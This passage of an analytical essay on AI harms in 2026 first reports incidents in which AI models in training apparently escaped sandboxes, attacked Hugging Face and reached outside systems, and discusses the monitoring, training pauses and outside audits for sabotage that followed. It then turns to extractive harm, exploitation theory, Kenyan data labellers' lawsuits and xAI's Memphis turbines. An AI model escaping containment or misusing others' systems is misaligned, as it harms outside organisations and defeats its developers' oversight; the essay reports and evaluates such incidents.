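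The finding depends on OpenAI's own tests and on the opinions of experts it consulted. A company can gain attention by calling its product dangerously powerful, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the result, and the expense of doing so makes publicity a less likely motive. The case also supports testing before release, because OpenAI found the ability in time to strengthen the safeguards before customers could use it.

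### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped some research that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored.

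These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got out of an environment that OpenAI had designed to have no internet access. It reached a chatbot run by another organisation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. There is no report that the operator lost anything, so this seems to have been a near miss. California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing trouble, but its response was still slow for a system that can act in seconds.

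OpenAI then paused its most advanced training. It resumed the training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The company now trains these models without live internet access. They practise browsing and using applications in a stored copy of part of the web, and OpenAI says neither training nor most testing requires the live web. This suggests that the earlier risk to outsiders was at least partly avoidable, although building a convincing substitute takes work.

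The new arrangement may still have faults. Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. The company has since issued fixes and tightened its restrictions. It has also reserved computing power to run these attacks continuously, apparently because it thinks the first round may have missed some weaknesses.

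Anthropic slowed down for a different reason. It delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share-offering documents, which became public on 26 October according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The new model was still being planned, so it had no weights to steal and could not have harmed anyone. METR had recommended this kind of precaution in 2025.

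The filing is stronger evidence than a promise on a company's website because American law makes companies liable for false statements in filings. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind its competitors. But the delay doesn't show how likely a theft was, or that public safety was the only motive, since Anthropic would want to protect its weights even if a thief could do no harm with them.

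No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy the weights while leaving the original in place, and has good reason to keep quiet.

### How far to trust the accounts, and how bad the harm was

Companies supplied most of this evidence about themselves. They have reasons to play down their failures, and they control the records that could contradict their accounts. The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case because the victim ran its own investigation. METR and Redwood provided another check, but they saw limited records and had access for only six days.

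Even in this case, accounts differ on who noticed first. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Perhaps OpenAI's staff saw something odd but did not understand it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

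California's figures suggest that public disclosures leave out many incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas the company had publicly reported 27. Losing control doesn't always mean that an agent attacked somebody, so the larger number may include many harmless cases. As the plaintiff, California also has an interest in making OpenAI look bad. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it also implies that the problem is widespread. The number of victims could be higher than the public record suggests because, according to thezvi, OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to reveal their own cases.

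The known harm is limited. Organisations lost control of their systems and accounts, some people's private data was exposed, and security staff had to clean up after tests they had not agreed to. None of the reports mentions a death or lasting damage to an essential service. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His position gives him unusual knowledge of these systems, but this is a forecast, and the 2026 incidents did far less harm than he describes.

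People may now blame AI for unrelated accidents. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American air traffic. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible, although he was almost certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug, and that nobody has produced evidence linking them to AI agents.

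Better evidence may come from outsiders with more access. In November OpenAI announced a trial in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by the models, but it can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

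## What makes a cost of production extractive

Extractive harm comes from the way companies obtain the materials, work and data that go into a model, so it can occur even when the model works as its developer intended. For example, a mining company may drive a village off its land long before anyone trains a model on chips containing metal mined there. By contrast, the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 were harmed because models misbehaved.

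### From mines to data

The idea was applied to other industries before AI. In Latin America, critics of mining and industrial farming use "extractivism" to mean an economy that depends on taking raw materials from the land and exporting them. Mezzadra and Neilson (2017), in *On the multiple frontiers of extraction*, describe how the debate changed when progressive governments in the region spent part of the export income on social programmes. Critics called this "neo-extractivism" and objected that the exports still damaged the environment and dispossessed Indigenous and peasant communities, even if more people shared the money.

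Mezzadra and Neilson find the literal meaning of extraction, the forced removal of materials and living things from the earth, too narrow. In their wider sense, a business also extracts when it profits from human cooperation that it did not organise. A factory owner organises the work on his production line, whereas a social media company records friendships and arguments that its users organise themselves, and profits from analysing the records. Users agree to this by accepting terms that hardly anyone reads, and Mezzadra and Neilson place this agreement somewhere between consent and coercion. Gago and Mezzadra also argue for a wider concept in *A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital* (2018), starting from the Latin American debates.

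In 2018 Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler applied the idea to AI in *Anatomy of an AI System*, which maps the life of one product, the Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions. Parsons (2021), in *Mining More Than Data*, follows the device from the mine through smelting, assembly and years of recording its owner to a waste dump in a country such as Ghana or Pakistan. Crawford and Joler's map connects the extraction of material resources, human labour and data. It shows the Echo's owners as both customers and suppliers, because Amazon keeps their spoken commands and uses them to improve its software.

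Crawford and Joler credit Mezzadra and Neilson with using "extractivism" to name what links these kinds of taking. Mezzadra and Neilson are warier of the word and decline to call extractivism the dominant form of capitalism, because people associate the term too closely with mines and plantations, and because finance, logistics and ordinary factory work also matter. Their essay therefore supports looking for extraction in AI, but not the claim that extraction explains the whole industry.

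Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, widens the focus from one speaker to AI as a whole, which she calls "an extractive industry". She argues that making AI depends on exploiting energy and minerals, cheap labour and data, and that companies take more and more from "those least able to resist". Extraction in this sense involves unequal power. Crawford wants critics to focus more on power than on ethics, partly because technology companies write their own ethical principles and seldom suffer much for breaking them.

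Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry later focused on data in *The Data Grab* (2024). According to Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, they argue that AI companies treat data about human life as if it were "just there" for the taking. Their criticism also applies to the treatment of people who have never worked for an AI company or lived near a mine.

### A working definition

Crawford's account of extraction is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. The earlier definition of extractive harm is narrower, with three conditions: the people who bear the burden supply an input, the terms are unequal, and most of the gain goes to others.

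The input might be ore, water, land, work or writing. This condition excludes people harmed by a finished product, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, because they supplied no input.

The terms are unequal when the producer, or a firm it buys from, has much more power over them than the suppliers do. It helps to ask whether the suppliers could refuse, bargain or find out what they were agreeing to. A formal agreement doesn't guarantee any of this. Mezzadra and Neilson discuss the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea, where the Ipili people own the surface of the land and the national government owns what lies beneath it. The government can lease the mine to outsiders whether or not the Ipili consent, though the mine has to pay them for the land and plants it damages.

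The gain is harder to assess. Crawford and Joler contrast a cobalt miner earning about a dollar a day with Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who made an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. But Bezos's fortune came from the whole of Amazon, so this comparison doesn't show who gained from the cobalt. Comparing suppliers with an entire company would also count nearly everyone as a victim, including a well-paid engineer who receives a tiny fraction of the profits. It is fairer to compare what each side gains from their deal.

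A burden counts even if payment outweighs it. A labourer who injures his back has suffered a setback, however good his wages are. An extractive burden can also be trivial. Google's reCAPTCHA makes people prove they are human by picking out pictures of cars or houses, and Google uses their answers to train image recognition. The people answering can't negotiate, and Google keeps the trained system. This arguably meets all three conditions, but it takes each person only a few seconds.

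### Externality, pollution, theft and exploitation

Crawford argues that the technology industry never bears the true costs of the mining it relies on. Some of these costs are externalities, some are extractive, and some are both. If a mine diverts a farmer's water, his loss is an externality because he has no contract with the mine. It can also be extractive, because the mine uses his water. If mining damages a miner's lungs, his injury isn't an externality, because he has a contract with the mine, but it may still be extractive.

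The carbon emissions from a data centre are an externality for a family on another continent whose home floods more often as the climate warms, but they are not an extractive harm to that family, because it supplied nothing to the data centre. Crawford includes carbon in her account, so the definition here is narrower than hers. Counting the family's share of the atmosphere as something it supplied would make all pollution extractive, and the word would add nothing. If a chip factory poisons a stream, the harm to the people living there is extractive only if they also supply something to the factory, such as their labour or their water.

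Theft means taking someone's property without permission. A company with a valid mining lease isn't legally stealing, even if the lease's terms are terrible for the people who live there. A burglar who sells a stolen television is a thief, but he hasn't used the television to produce anything.

Exploitation is the concept closest to extraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, so calling a deal exploitative is a criticism. Whether a burden is extractive depends on who supplies the input, who controls the terms and who gains. These facts may make unfairness likely, but they don't establish it. Exploitation also extends well beyond production, for example to a con artist who preys on elderly people.

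There is some evidence that people connect exploitation with both power and gain. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs on a scale from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. Ratings rose when one side gained more and when one side had a monopoly. When both were true, ratings rose by more than the sum of the two effects. People also judged exploitation more severe when the power came from an injustice, whereas disrespect and bad luck mattered much less.

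Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, and the public gave slightly more to unequal outcomes, but the two groups broadly agreed. This is a reason to require both unequal terms and unequal gain before calling a cost of production extractive. The survey is limited evidence, though, because selling a mug is very different from mining cobalt, and the survey measured how people use a word rather than what they owe each other.

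### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Some people take data work because it is the best job they can get. Even if both they and the company gain, the arrangement may still be exploitative, because exploitation can benefit the person exploited, as the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller takes unfair advantage of her, but she still benefits because she would rather lose the money than her life.

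Defenders of such deals can appeal to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. Suppose a company has no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi but offers data work there at a low wage. People accept freely, nobody else loses, and everyone involved prefers the jobs to no jobs. Since the company would have done nothing wrong by staying away, it seems to follow that offering the jobs can't be worse. The argument is stronger here than in the desert case, where most people would say the seller has a duty to help.

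One reply is that a fair deal is a better comparison than no deal. The encyclopedia imagines an employer who gains $10 from an hour's work and pays $3 for it, when a worker needs at least $2 to get by. The two sides have $8 of benefit to divide:

benefit to divide = $10 − $2 = $8  
employer's share = $10 − $3 = $7  
worker's share = $3 − $2 = $1

An equal division would require a wage of $6 and give each side $4. The worker is $1 an hour better off than with no job and $3 an hour worse off than with an equal division. Both comparisons are correct, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which one matters morally.

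Fairness can't just be a matter of dividing the benefit equally, either. Suppose the hiker would pay up to $1 million to stay alive. She gains $999,000 from buying the water, while the seller gains less than $1,000. She still seems to be the victim, even though she receives about 99.9% of the benefit.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke used the market price instead. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a well-fed one, provided the buyers could afford it. But it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. By Locke's standard, the desert seller acts unjustly, but low pay for data work would probably be acceptable wherever it was the going rate. Anyone who thinks a going rate can be unfair therefore needs a different standard.

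Philosophers disagree about what makes exploitation wrong. Snyder (2024), in *Exploitation without Fairness*, sorts their theories by whether the wrong lies in an unfair division of benefits, excessive gains from structural injustice, or a failure of respect. Ferguson (2025), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that taking too large a share is not what makes exploitation wrong. For Gilabert, in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, the wrong is using greater power to make other people benefit you more than they ought to. Gilabert's account fits extractive harm best because it includes both the unequal power and the gain from using it.

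Another objection targets the non-worseness claim directly. A landlord doesn't have to let her spare room, but if she lets it to a homeless man, she must repair its dangerous gas heater, even if he would rather live with the heater as it is than sleep outside. Dealing with someone can create new duties toward them. Similarly, a company could owe its workers fair pay even if it never owed them a job. The non-worseness claim can therefore fail, though this argument leaves open how much pay would be fair.

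### Why the worker has no better option

The non-worseness claim takes the worker's lack of alternatives as given. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this lack was what most needed explaining. She argued that many people who follow the rules and pursue ordinary aims can together produce a system that leaves others vulnerable to deprivation or domination, and that everyone who takes part in such a system shares responsibility for changing it, including those who have done nothing wrong. Jugov (2025), in *What is Structural Injustice?*, lists global chains of labour exploitation among the usual examples.

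An essay on Philosophy News applies this kind of thinking to insecure work, using the example of a woman called Toni. Her race, gender and background of poverty limited her choices, and legal rules that appeared legitimate made her position worse, while many other people benefited. Her contract alone would show none of this. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures*, a 2025 article, similarly criticizes applied philosophers for often treating structural injustice as irrelevant to what makes exploitation wrong.

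For data work, Young's approach shifts attention from a single wage to the reasons people accept it, such as unemployment or a client's ability to move the work to a cheaper country. The client may not have caused these conditions, but it can gain from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a system that makes people vulnerable doesn't itself gain from their vulnerability. A structural account should still identify the people and companies that benefit.

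Competition can make it hard for one company to behave better. Kuch's *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* argues that markets allow exploitation, encourage it and even pressure firms to engage in it. A data-labelling firm that doubled its wages might lose its contracts to a cheaper rival. This is a reason to set a minimum standard for the whole trade rather than appeal to one manager's conscience.

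When participants share responsibility, each can wait for the others to act. A participant may not even know what it is contributing to. Crawford and Joler report that Intel took more than four years to understand its supply chain well enough to be sure that its processors contained no tantalum from Congo.

The structural reply also doesn't refute all of the non-worseness claim. A company that leaves Nairobi in protest at injustice could make its former workers poorer. The claim is therefore a good argument against simply leaving, though a poor one against paying more. Wertheimer drew a related distinction between whether exploitation is wrong and whether outsiders should intervene. A government could consistently condemn a wage but hesitate to ban it if it expected the ban to eliminate the jobs.

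### Four hard cases

A doctor who earns $150 an hour checking a model's medical answers, and who could return to her clinic at any time, can refuse tasks and ask for more money. Any burden she bears therefore isn't extractive, even if the company gains far more from her work than she does. Headaches from the screen, for example, would be an ordinary workplace harm. But high pay alone doesn't settle the matter. If losing the job would force her to leave the country, she might be unable to refuse anything.

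Suppose a woman labels violent images for $3 an hour because every other job open to her pays less. She is glad to have the work, but it gives her nightmares. She can't bargain, and the client keeps most of the benefit. The nightmares are an extractive harm even though the job leaves her better off overall. If the work were safe and pleasant but badly paid, her complaint would mainly be that the company had wronged her, because the wage would leave her worse off only compared with a fair one.

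A welfare payment large enough to live on would improve a worker's position by letting her turn down a job, but she could still be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an employer can pay an unfair wage even to someone who doesn't have to work.

In the next case, an essayist put a piece online ten years ago and expects to earn nothing more from it. A company copies it to train a model without asking her, and keeps the gain. She has lost nothing, so there is no extractive harm. The company may still have wronged her by ignoring her right to decide, whatever courts conclude about copyright.

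The answer changes if clients start using the model for work they would otherwise have commissioned from her. Even then, leaving out her essay would not have kept those commissions for her, because the model draws on the work of a vast number of writers. Her loss comes from the copying of writers' work in general, so it makes more sense to assess the terms and the gain for writers as a group.

Using people's data can also burden them even if they never hoped to earn money from it. Parsons describes datasets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that contained police photographs of people under arrest. These people couldn't consent to being photographed, let alone to the use of the photographs in training. Unlike the essayist, who chose to publish, they lost some of their privacy.

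The last case is a town that welcomes a data centre. Crawford describes how Google's lobbyists negotiated for six months with officials around The Dalles, in Oregon, and obtained tax exemptions, guaranteed cheap energy and the use of a fibre-optic network the city had built. According to a 2008 estimate, the site would use enough energy for 82,000 homes. Because the officials agreed to all this, a defender of the non-worseness claim would say the town must have preferred the deal to no data centre.

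A town can welcome a deal and still have bargained from weakness, because the company can build elsewhere but the town can't move. Towns that compete for the same project may also bid away most of what they hoped to gain, and officials may accept terms that many residents would reject. At Porgera, the Ipili who benefited most were the group's "big men", while others lived with the damage. A data centre would probably be extractive if residents' bills rose to supply a company that paid little tax and could dictate its terms, but probably not if the company paid its full taxes and covered the cost of its power and water.

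### Is data extraction only a metaphor, and is every industry extractive?

Sceptics can say that "data extraction" is a figure of speech that makes copying sound as destructive as mining, since a company that copies an essay leaves the original intact. Even sympathetic readers have doubts about such broad terms. Beer, in *AI as extraction*, finds Crawford's attention to the physical side of AI compelling, but wonders whether one analysis can cover so many different materials coherently.

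Mezzadra and Neilson argue that the two businesses are alike in that both profit from something they did not create. Drawing on the anthropologist Anna Tsing, they also point out that even a raw material like coal becomes a commodity only after people have transported, sorted and graded it. Text likewise has to be filtered before it is much use for training.

This is enough to justify using one word for both, but the sceptics are right about depletion. Mining removes copper from a hillside, while copied data remains available to everyone who had it before. Evidence that mines cause damage therefore doesn't show that copying data does. Claims of a burden on writers or internet users need separate evidence, for instance of lost income or lost privacy.

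Another objection is that every industry is extractive in this sense. Clothes, coffee and phones all depend on people with little bargaining power. If Kuch is right that the market itself is structurally exploitative, AI companies are doing what other companies do, and singling them out looks arbitrary.

Much of this complaint is true, but it doesn't undermine the definition, which classifies particular burdens rather than whole industries. The doctor and the woman who labels violent images could work on the same model, and only she would suffer an extractive harm. It doesn't help her that garment workers are in a similar position. The complaint is a reason not to call AI an especially extractive industry without comparing it with others. Blame is also harder to assign, because a tantalum miner faces the same danger whether the metal ends up in a data centre or a phone.

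AI is most distinctive in its use of data. Crawford and Joler argue that it differs from other consumer technology because it relies on vast quantities of images, text and video that people have made. A coffee company also needs land and labour, but it doesn't need its customers' letters and photographs.

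## Documented costs to workers, communities and environments

The woman who labels violent images for $3 an hour is an invented example, but the contractor Sama paid people in Kenya less than that to label abusive text for OpenAI. Sama is a San Francisco company that prepares data for technology firms, and it had more than 3,000 workers in East Africa in 2025. Much of the detailed evidence about African data workers concerns Sama, and a good deal of it is about moderating social media rather than building AI.

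### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, Perrigo revealed that OpenAI relied on low-paid workers to make ChatGPT produce less abusive text. The workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that a separate AI system could learn to detect such material. TIME traces this method to social media companies such as Facebook.

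The labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), which summarises the investigation. OpenAI confirmed that workers in Kenya had helped develop a tool for tagging problematic content.

Any burden this work imposed is unusually easy to attribute to AI, because OpenAI commissioned the labels for its own system. The size of that burden is less clear. A low wage may be a wrong rather than a harm. Reading descriptions of abuse for hours is a more direct burden, but the pay figures don't show how many workers suffered lasting effects.

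Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Even if that is true of its workforce as a whole, it is not evidence of how the people labelling text for OpenAI fared.

### Conditions at Sama since 2023

Sama stopped moderating social media in March 2023. Its staff now label images, check data and evaluate models, so Fairwork's (2025) assessment of the company is mainly about people who help to build AI. Fairwork is a research project at the University of Oxford that rates employers.

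Fairwork's researchers studied documents, met managers and interviewed 32 current or recent workers. Sama agreed to take part but did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff, so they found workers through unions, academics and a public call on social media. This probably attracted people with complaints. The interviews can show whether a policy fails in practice, but not how often.

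Fairwork gives employers up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama scored 3 out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023, though conditions did not necessarily get worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama credit for promised improvements, but in 2025 it counted only policies already in place and promises that had produced results. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out 7 of its 24 earlier commitments. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence of good practice, but it doesn't prove bad practice.

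The interviews showed that some workers had to attend meetings, correct earlier tasks or go to wellness sessions outside their paid hours. When Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as paid work. Sama had promised to make one-year contracts the default but had not done so. As of October 2025, it offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for several years.

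Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum, and on time. Its objection is that the wages fall short of a living wage, because Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. For someone who works 45 hours a week, this comes to:

$238.40 ÷ (45 × 52 ÷ 12) ≈ $1.22 an hour

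A 40-hour week would give about $1.38 an hour. Either figure is close to the lowest pay OpenAI's labellers had received. Many of Sama's staff may earn more than the minimum, and changing exchange rates make the comparison rough, but pay for the lowest-paid jobs doesn't seem to have risen much since TIME's investigation.

Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta, which was one of Sama's largest clients, said it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. These replies are compatible with Fairwork's finding on pay, because a wage several times the legal minimum can still be too low to support a family.

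The jobs are a benefit in a country where 11.9% of people aged 15 to 24 are unemployed, according to a World Bank estimate that Fairwork cites. They are also insecure. In April 2026 Sama announced that 1,108 staff would lose their jobs because Meta had ended a contract. The layoffs show how little control these workers have over their terms of work, but they also support the warning that workers may suffer when a client simply leaves.

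### A survey and an audit of contracts

Members of the African Content Moderators Union have worked with academics on two studies of their industry. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) used company websites and workers' knowledge to identify 17 firms that moderate content or label data. Ten of them operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. The map is more reliable for the firms' locations than for their sizes, since its figure of more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, is surely a mistake.

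Pidoux and colleagues also sent out an online questionnaire, which 81 people answered at least in part. Of the 62 who gave their actual working hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 56 complained of low pay, 54 of high emotional stress and 47 of a lack of psychological support. Fifty-two feared reprisals if they spoke up.

Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less. (The study reports 42, apparently because it leaves out five people who earned under $100.) For comparison, average earnings in Kenya are about $590 a month.

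These figures don't show how common such problems are. The union helped write the questionnaire, distributed it through its own network and wanted the results for its campaign. Most respondents had lost or left their jobs, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Still, the agreement among respondents is evidence that a substantial group of people had these problems.

The bigger difficulty in using the survey to assess the costs of building AI is that 78 of the 81 respondents were moderators, and only 21 had ever labelled data. Pidoux and colleagues reply that the division between moderation and data labelling is artificial. Moderators' decisions help to train automatic detectors, and developers use social media posts to train language models. Some of the burden on moderators is therefore a cost of building AI, but nobody can work out how much from the survey. Platforms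 would need people to remove illegal posts even if nobody used the results to train AI.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Sama and its competitor Teleperformance. European Union data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. It can protect workers in Africa if their employer has operations in Europe, as both companies do. Five former workers requested their files under this law between November 2024 and March 2025. Both companies at first replied that the law didn't apply, then handed over some of the documents.

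Four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment, and two also received the non-disclosure agreements they had signed. The documents show that the companies had told them little about the work. One man's title was "customer service representative", and his recruiter had told him he would only translate text, but he ended up moderating content. A description of a Sama moderator's duties did not use the words "content moderation" or warn of traumatic material.

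The contracts also let managers change a worker's hours and place of work. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months. The non-disclosure agreements covered facts about the workers' own employment and lasted for five years after they left, which would make it risky for them to compare conditions or organise.

The five campaigners who took part in the study as co-researchers can't represent a whole industry, but the companies wrote these documents, so the evidence doesn't depend on the workers' memories. It is directly relevant to whether the terms were unequal, because people can't bargain over risks that nobody has described to them. Not all of the pay was low. The two Sama moderators received 60,000 shillings a month, including an allowance, which is almost twice the minimum Sama set for its Kenyan staff in 2025.

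### What Kenyan courts have decided

Former moderators have brought two cases against Meta and Sama in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, according to an overview by Nothias (2026). Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. In March 2023 more than 180 others sued over their dismissal. They claim that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

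The moderators say they spent hours watching videos of murders and child abuse without enough access to counsellors. They also allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Differences in the cost of living may explain part of that gap. Even if the court accepts every claim, most of the harm would have come from running social media rather than from building AI.

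Most rulings so far have concerned whether the cases can go ahead. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it had no presence in the country and didn't employ the moderators. The labour court rejected this argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024. Outsourcing therefore doesn't automatically protect a foreign company from a lawsuit in Kenya, though Meta could still win at trial.

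Besides winning the right to sue, the moderators were briefly protected by temporary orders that a judge issued in June 2023. The orders halted the redundancies, required the companies to keep paying the moderators, and required Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The judge also asked Kenyan authorities to review the law on digital work (Mc Laughlin, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*, 2023).

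These gains did not last. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that another judge found that December that Meta had not deliberately defied the order to pay wages. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal later declined to uphold the orders on redundancies and pay. In 2026 one of the moderators said they were still receiving no mental health care.

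Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) describes the latest major ruling, in April 2026. The court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination over her sworn statement, along with people who had made statements for Sama and the workplace safety authorities. It also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. The court did not decide whether Meta or Sama had mistreated anyone, so an article carried by allAfrica could mislead readers by announcing that it had "ruled in favour of" 187 moderators.

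The moderators say O'Hanlon misleadingly claimed in her statement that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them. Her answers under cross-examination could still help the court decide how much control Meta had over people whom another company formally employed.

The larger case was in court again on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that the allegations have not yet been established. The following month, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and stricter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026). The organisation argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits from their work distances itself.

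### The lawsuit over smart-glasses footage

In a newer lawsuit with a closer connection to AI, 30 former workers are suing Meta and Sama over work that included training AI on footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). The workers have also given the court what appears to be a manual for training AI, with instructions to write answers that a human user would find helpful.

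One of the workers says that everything he had to label on his first day was sexual, which his job description had not mentioned. He alleges that some of the material involved children aged 13 to 18, and that the workers later saw bombings, gunfights and strangling in real time through the glasses. When he objected, he says, he received a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Sama made him redundant on 30 April 2026.

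He believes the companies wanted to stop the workers from pursuing their complaints. But Sama announced its mass layoffs the same month, so the loss of Meta's contract could also explain his redundancy. The denials Muthoni reports seem to concern the older case, in which Meta, Sama and Majorel said professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. The workers reportedly want 3.6 billion shillings in total, or 100 million each, but 30 payments of 100 million would come to only 3 billion.

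If the allegations about the glasses are true, the harm from that part of the work came from building AI, and it may have extended to people in the footage who never agreed to let strangers watch them. But Muthoni says the workers also kept Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram clean, so the court might have to decide which tasks caused which injuries.

### Air pollution from xAI's data centre in Memphis

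AI's share is much easier to establish when a company builds a data centre specifically for AI. xAI trains its Grok models at Colossus, a data centre in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The company installed gas turbines there because it wanted more electricity than the local grid could supply right away. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can irritate the lungs and help form smog. Nearby neighbourhoods include Boxtown, a mostly Black community that already lived with pollution from other industries.

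In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had installed as many as 35 turbines without the necessary permits. xAI said its temporary generators complied with the law. In July 2025 the county health department granted the company a permit for 15 turbines.

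The permit regulated later emissions but didn't establish how much pollution residents had already breathed or whether it had made anyone ill. Other industrial sites nearby make that hard to determine. Nearly all the turbines' emissions came from powering AI, but a rise in asthma attacks, for example, could have several causes.

The fumes are an externality for the neighbours but not an extractive harm, because xAI gains nothing when they breathe them. A stronger case for calling the site extractive would be based on the water and grid electricity that the data centre takes from the city, and on whether residents had any say over the terms.

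### Wider environmental damage

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) look beyond individual sites in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment funded by Germany's research ministry. They conclude that environmental damage from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while the benefits go mainly to a few well-resourced organisations. They blame concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy.

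This matches the unequal terms and unequal gain in the definition of extractive harm, but much of the assessment is about the effects of using AI. Schön and colleagues define systemic environmental risks as those that come mainly from AI's spread through society and industry, rather than from the resources it consumes directly. One of their case studies concerns oil and gas. If an oil company used AI to extract more oil, the extra pollution would come from using a finished model, not from producing it. Their review of mining, chip factories, data centres and electronic waste is more relevant to extractive harm.

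Schön and colleagues' method is better suited to identifying kinds of damage than to measuring them. They searched the literature between June and August 2025 without a systematic protocol, one of them chose which sources to include, and they read mainly work in English. They also interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies. They acknowledge these limits and treat the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence of how common a problem is.

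Company secrecy makes it harder to work out AI's share of the damage. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey scenario in which AI accounts for around 70% of data centre capacity by 2030. This is a forecast for the whole world, so people living beside a particular data centre can't learn from it how much of the centre's water use is due to AI today.

Even with good data, an estimate of AI's share of a data centre's cooling water depends on whether it is based on processors or electricity. Suppose that 40% of the processors in a data centre run AI but use 70% of its electricity. Counting processors would attribute 40% of the cooling water to AI, while counting electricity would attribute 70%. Electricity is the better basis because the heat the cooling system must remove depends on the power the processors use. But residents can't do this calculation unless the operator publishes the figures.

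## How the two kinds of harm differ

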